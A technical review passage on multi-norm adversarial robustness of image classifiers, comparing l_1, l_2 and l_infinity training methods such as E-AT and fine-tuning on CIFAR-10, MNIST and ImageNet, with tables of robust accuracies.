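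The proof compares an input with label +1 after the l_infinity attack to an input with label −1 after the l_1 attack. In the first, the strong feature is +1 with probability p_0 and the weak features have mean −η. In the second, the strong feature was −1 with probability p_0 before the attack flipped it, so it is now +1 with probability p_0, and the weak features also have mean −η. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so any classifier's error rates on them add up to 1. The same is true of inputs with label −1 under the l_infinity attack and label +1 under the l_1 attack. The four error rates therefore add up to 2, and their average is 1/2. Better attacks could only raise this average.

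With p_0 = 95%, the two obvious classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | l_infinity, radius 0.108 | l_1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The theorem is consistent with the ball inclusions because neither of these balls contains the other. The l_infinity ball of radius 0.108 would fit inside an l_1 ball only if the l_1 radius were at least 333. Guarantees still transfer at the converted radii. The strong-feature classifier withstands every l_infinity perturbation smaller than 1, so it also withstands every l_1 perturbation smaller than 1, and it fails at exactly 1. For the weak-feature classifier, a typical input is 166 from the boundary in l_1 and 0.054 in l_infinity, a ratio of d. Both classifiers are linear, the first with one weight and the second with equal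 weights, and the conversion factors are exact in these two cases.

Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to any dual pair l_p and l_q with p below 2. The l_p length needed to reverse the weak features grows like d^(1/p − 1/2), while the l_q length shrinks at the same rate. At p = 2 both exponents are zero, so reversing the weak features takes an l_2 perturbation of length 2α however many there are, and no conflict follows from the argument.

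### What the toy model leaves out

The theorem depends on its radii. If the l_1 adversary had a radius of 0.9 instead of 2, the strong-feature classifier would be 95% accurate under both attacks, and there would be no conflict.

The model also has only the two extreme kinds of feature, one in a single value and one spread thinly over all of them, while images also contain features in between. Suppose two classes differ by 0.1 in each of 1,000 colour values. To reach the midpoint between the classes, an adversary needs an l_infinity perturbation of 0.05 or an l_1 perturbation of 50. Both are above the usual CIFAR-10 radii, so a classifier that used this feature could resist both attacks.

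Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that behave somewhat like the toy features. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks face the same conflict.

### The trade-off on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

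Training against several norms requires an attack in each. The standard method, projected gradient descent, works badly in l_1 because the steepest step changes only one entry of the input. Tramèr and Boneh wrote an l_1 attack that changes many of the most sensitive entries at each step. They then trained some networks on the attacks in all the norms, and others only on the attack that raised the loss most for each image.

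On CIFAR-10 they used a wide ResNet, an l_infinity radius of 4/255 and an l_1 radius of 7.8, and tested 1,000 images:

| Trained against | l_infinity | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l_1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both attacks on every image | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| The stronger attack on each image | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no trade-off, one network could match the specialists in both norms and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best network fell five points short. This gap is significant, but far smaller than the complete conflict in the theorem would suggest. The networks trained on both norms also reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so some of the gap may come from overfitting rather than a conflict between features.

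Tramèr and Boneh also tried an adversary that adds a fraction β of an l_1 perturbation to a fraction 1 − β of an l_infinity one. These mixtures make up the convex hull of the two balls, so an affine classifier that is robust to perturbations from both balls would also be robust to the mixtures. Under this attack, the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that the network was close to affine at these radii.

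MNIST was harder, with radii of 0.3 in l_infinity, 2 in l_2 and 10 in l_1. Networks trained separately for each norm reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy in their own norms, but no single network had a union accuracy above 52.4%.

Part of the problem was gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients are useless to an attack. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and the l_infinity-trained network learned first-layer units that don't respond to pixels below about 0.3. An l_infinity attack can't raise a 0 pixel above that threshold. An l_1 or l_2 attack can do so for a few pixels, but the gradient with respect to those pixels is zero until they cross it. Gradient-based l_1 and l_2 attacks therefore mostly failed, and the network appeared robust in norms it had never trained on. Attacks that need no gradients cut its accuracy to 12.1% in l_1 and 11.3% in l_2. Apparent transfer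 to another norm is thus weak evidence of real transfer unless the tests include gradient-free attacks.

### Training on the two extreme norms

Running three attacks for every image makes training about three times as slow. Croce and Hein's E-AT (Extreme norm Adversarial Training) uses only l_1 and l_infinity attacks, and only one of them per batch. It picks the norm at random, favouring the one in which the network currently makes more errors.

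They expected robustness in l_1 and l_infinity to extend to l_2 because of their convex-hull theorem, which shows that an affine classifier robust at the usual l_1 and l_infinity radii is also robust in l_2 up to a radius of 0.61. For an arbitrary classifier, robustness on the union of the two balls guarantees an l_2 radius of only 0.22, but they conjectured that neural networks would come close to 0.61.

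The table compares E-AT with four alternatives, each used to train the same PreAct ResNet-18 from scratch at the usual radii. Training against l_infinity alone takes 151 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images).

| Method | Attack used in training | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | strongest of the three | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
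| MSD | one attack that picks the best norm at each step | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | l_1 or l_infinity | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |
| SAT | one of the three at random | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| AVG | all three | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |

MAX and AVG are the two methods from Tramèr and Boneh. E-AT never trains on an l_2 attack, but its l_2 accuracy is slightly above MAX's and only 2.3 points below the l_2 specialist's. Croce and Hein found that the l_2 attack was almost never the strongest in MAX and MSD, so those methods hardly used it either.

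Another experiment distinguishes between the hull and union explanations. Croce and Hein varied the l_1 and l_infinity radii while keeping their product fixed, from 6 and 16/255 to 24 and 4/255. The hull's l_2 radius stays at about 0.61 for all these pairs, while the union's rises from 0.13 to more than 0.4. The l_2 robustness of the resulting networks hardly changed, so it followed the hull, as it would for an affine classifier.

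The hull radius also helps to explain when E-AT fails. *S2O* reports E-AT results for PreAct ResNet-18 with the l_2 radius raised to 1.5, well beyond the hull radius of 0.61, and the other two radii unchanged. E-AT's l_2 accuracy was 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for Tramèr and Boneh's training, which includes l_2 attacks. But the hull radius isn't a sharp limit. With an l_infinity radius of 2/255, the hull radius drops to 0.31, and E-AT still reached 64.1% at an l_2 radius of 0.5, half a percentage point above Tramèr and Boneh's method.

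### Moving a finished network to another norm

Fine-tuning means briefly continuing to train a finished network. Croce and Hein ran three epochs of fine-tuning on WideResNet-70-16, a very large network already trained against l_infinity attacks using CIFAR-10 and extra images. Full training usually takes dozens of epochs or more.

| Network | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained in l_infinity | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
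| After 3 epochs in l_2 | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| After 3 epochs in l_1 | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| After 3 epochs of E-AT | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% |

Three epochs of l_2 training brought the network to within two percentage points of the 81.7% that the same architecture reaches with full l_2 training. Three epochs of l_1 training raised its l_1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%. This was the highest l_1 accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at the time, but the previous record of 60.3% came from a much smaller network trained without extra data. E-AT raised the union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%.

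On ImageNet, one epoch of l_1 training raised the l_1 robust accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 33.9%. One epoch of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%. The radii were 4/255 for l_infinity, 2 for l_2 and 255 for l_1.

Fine-tuning also reduced some of the original robustness. In the l_1 rows of both experiments, l_infinity accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.7% to 25.2% on ImageNet. So fine-tuning largely trades robustness in one norm for robustness in another, and E-AT is a compromise between them.

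How well fine-tuning works still depends on the starting network. Fine-tuning an ordinary network with E-AT for three epochs gave much lower accuracy on both clean and attacked images. Fine-tuning the l_infinity-trained PreAct ResNet-18 gave a union accuracy of 42.2%, almost the same as the 42.4% from full training. Adversarial training in l_infinity must therefore give a network something useful for l_1 robustness, even though l_1 attacks succeed on nearly every image before fine-tuning.

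### Results from 2026

Networks trained in l_infinity are still weak in l_1. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimisers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, on PreAct ResNet-18 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, so its figures are directly comparable with Croce and Hein's. With the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, l_infinity training gave 45.8% in l_infinity, 58.2% in l_2 and 8.1% in l_1. Switching to the newer Muon optimiser raised the l_1 figure only to 10.2%.

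Alternating l_1 and l_infinity attacks, much as E-AT does, gave a union accuracy of 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent and 39.3% with Muon at the best point in training. These results are close to the 42.4% that Croce and Hein reported for their own method, and are a useful check on it from another group. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 35.1% with stochastic gradient descent and 37.8% with Muon, so overfitting affected accuracy more than the choice of optimiser did.

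*S2O* adds a penalty on correlations between weights to an earlier multi-norm method by Jiang and Singh. It reports these union accuracies for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Radii (l_infinity, l_2, l_1) | E-AT | Tramèr and Boneh's method | Jiang and Singh's method | With the *S2O* penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% |

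Neither row is comparable with the results at the usual radii, and the difference between the rows does not measure progress. The penalty adds 0.8 points in one setting and 0.4 in the other. Croce and Hein found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points between repeated runs of multi-norm fine-tuning, so confirming gains this small would require repeated runs. The results also come from the paper's own evaluation.

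Zhang and Wang avoid forcing one set of weights to serve every norm. They train one network against l_1 attacks and another against l_infinity attacks, find a path of fairly robust networks between the two, and take several specialists from that path. A router then chooses a specialist for each image at a few layers of the combined network. In their own tests, it had higher union accuracy than MSD with the same base architecture:

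| Dataset | Radii (l_infinity, l_2, l_1) | MSD | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 4/255, 2, 75 | 35.8% | 39.7% |

Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the first row. Zhang and Wang designed an l_infinity attack that steers the router towards the l_1 specialist and makes that specialist fail. It reduced accuracy to 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. If the attack used the same l_infinity radius as the main tests, true union accuracy can't be higher than these figures. The advantage over MSD would then disappear on CIFAR-100 but remain on ImageNet-100.

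L_1 is also the easiest of the three norms in their ImageNet-100 results, at 67.6%, whereas it was the hardest in Croce and Hein's ImageNet results. The smaller l_1 radius, 75 instead of 255, probably explains much of this difference, though the datasets and networks also differ.

Zhang and Wang, like *S2O*, evaluate with AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard. Scionis and colleagues have since built sets of attacks that are often stronger. Their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network on each image, so one run gives the accuracy at every radius. An algorithm then divides the queries, or passes through the network, among the attacks by repeatedly making the addition that most improves the overall result per query.

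The new attack sets were tested on 13 defences that hadn't been used to choose the attacks. With 4,000 queries per image, the sets matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 defences in l_2 and 8 in l_1. With 12,000 queries, they did so on all 13 in l_1. In l_infinity, they matched or beat it on 10. Existing multi-norm accuracies may therefore be somewhat too high, especially where l_1 accuracy limits union accuracy. But the comparison covers whole curves of accuracy against radius, so it doesn't show how much any accuracy reported at an l_1 radius of 12 would fall.

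### Measured transfer against the worst case

The conversion factor gives the radius within which robustness in the training norm guarantees robustness in another norm. The next table compares that radius with the one Croce and Hein used to test PreAct ResNet-18. The last column shows the accuracy of the network trained in the test norm.

| Training norm → test norm | Converted radius | Test radius ÷ converted radius | Accuracy | Specialist's accuracy |
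|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 → l_2 | 0.217 | 2.3 | 64.9% | 68.7% |
| l_2 → l_infinity | 2.3/255 | 3.5 | 27.3% | 48.1% |
| l_1 → l_infinity | 1.0/255 | 8.0 | 22.1% | 48.1% |
| l_infinity → l_2 | 0.031 | 16 | 59.7% | 68.7% |
| l_2 → l_1 | 0.5 | 24 | 25.3% | 59.5% |
| l_infinity → l_1 | 0.031 | 383 | 6.3% | 59.5% |

Every test uses a radius larger than the converted one, so the inclusions alone would allow zero accuracy in every row. Ordinary training gives about that accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's undefended CIFAR-10 network scored 0.0% in both l_1 and l_infinity, at smaller radii than these. The networks in the table all do better than this worst case, and much better in five of the six rows.

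The gap between the radii doesn't fully explain the differences in transfer. Transfer from l_infinity to l_2 keeps most of the specialist's accuracy at 16 times the converted radius, while transfer from l_1 to l_infinity keeps less than half at 8 times. The l_2 test, at radius 0.5, is the mildest of the three, since every network in the experiment scores close to 60% or more on it.

The affine case suggests why l_infinity training helps in l_2 but not in l_1. For an affine classifier to be as robust at an l_2 radius of 0.5 as at an l_infinity radius of 8/255, its weights must be at least as spread out as equal weights on 254 of the 3,072 colour values. To be equally robust at an l_1 radius of 12, no single value may carry more than 1/383 of the total weight. One large weight can therefore violate the l_1 condition while hardly affecting the l_2 one. The l_1 adversary can also move twelve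 values across their full range, while l_infinity training changes no value by more than 8/255.

Robustness to changes in a few pixels follows a similar pattern. Croce and Hein attacked a larger CIFAR-10 network, WideResNet-28-10, with perturbations limited only in how many pixels they change. Accuracy under attack was 40.9% after l_1 training, 13.2% after l_2 training and 7.3% after l_infinity training. An l_1 guarantee at radius 12 covers every change to 12 colour values, but guarantees at the usual l_2 and l_infinity radii don't cover every change to even one.

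The architecture can matter as much as the norm. Croce and Hein tested two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and the small vision transformer DeiT-S, that Bai and colleagues had trained against l_infinity attacks. Their robust accuracies at an l_infinity radius of 4/255 were nearly equal, at 36.7% for the ResNet-50 and 35.6% for the transformer. At an l_2 radius of 2, about 128 times the converted radius, the ResNet-50 scored 15.6% and the transformer 40.1%. The conversion factor is the same for both networks, so the difference must come from what they learned. At an l_1 radius of 255, the ResNet-50 scored 0.0% and the transformer 3.1%.
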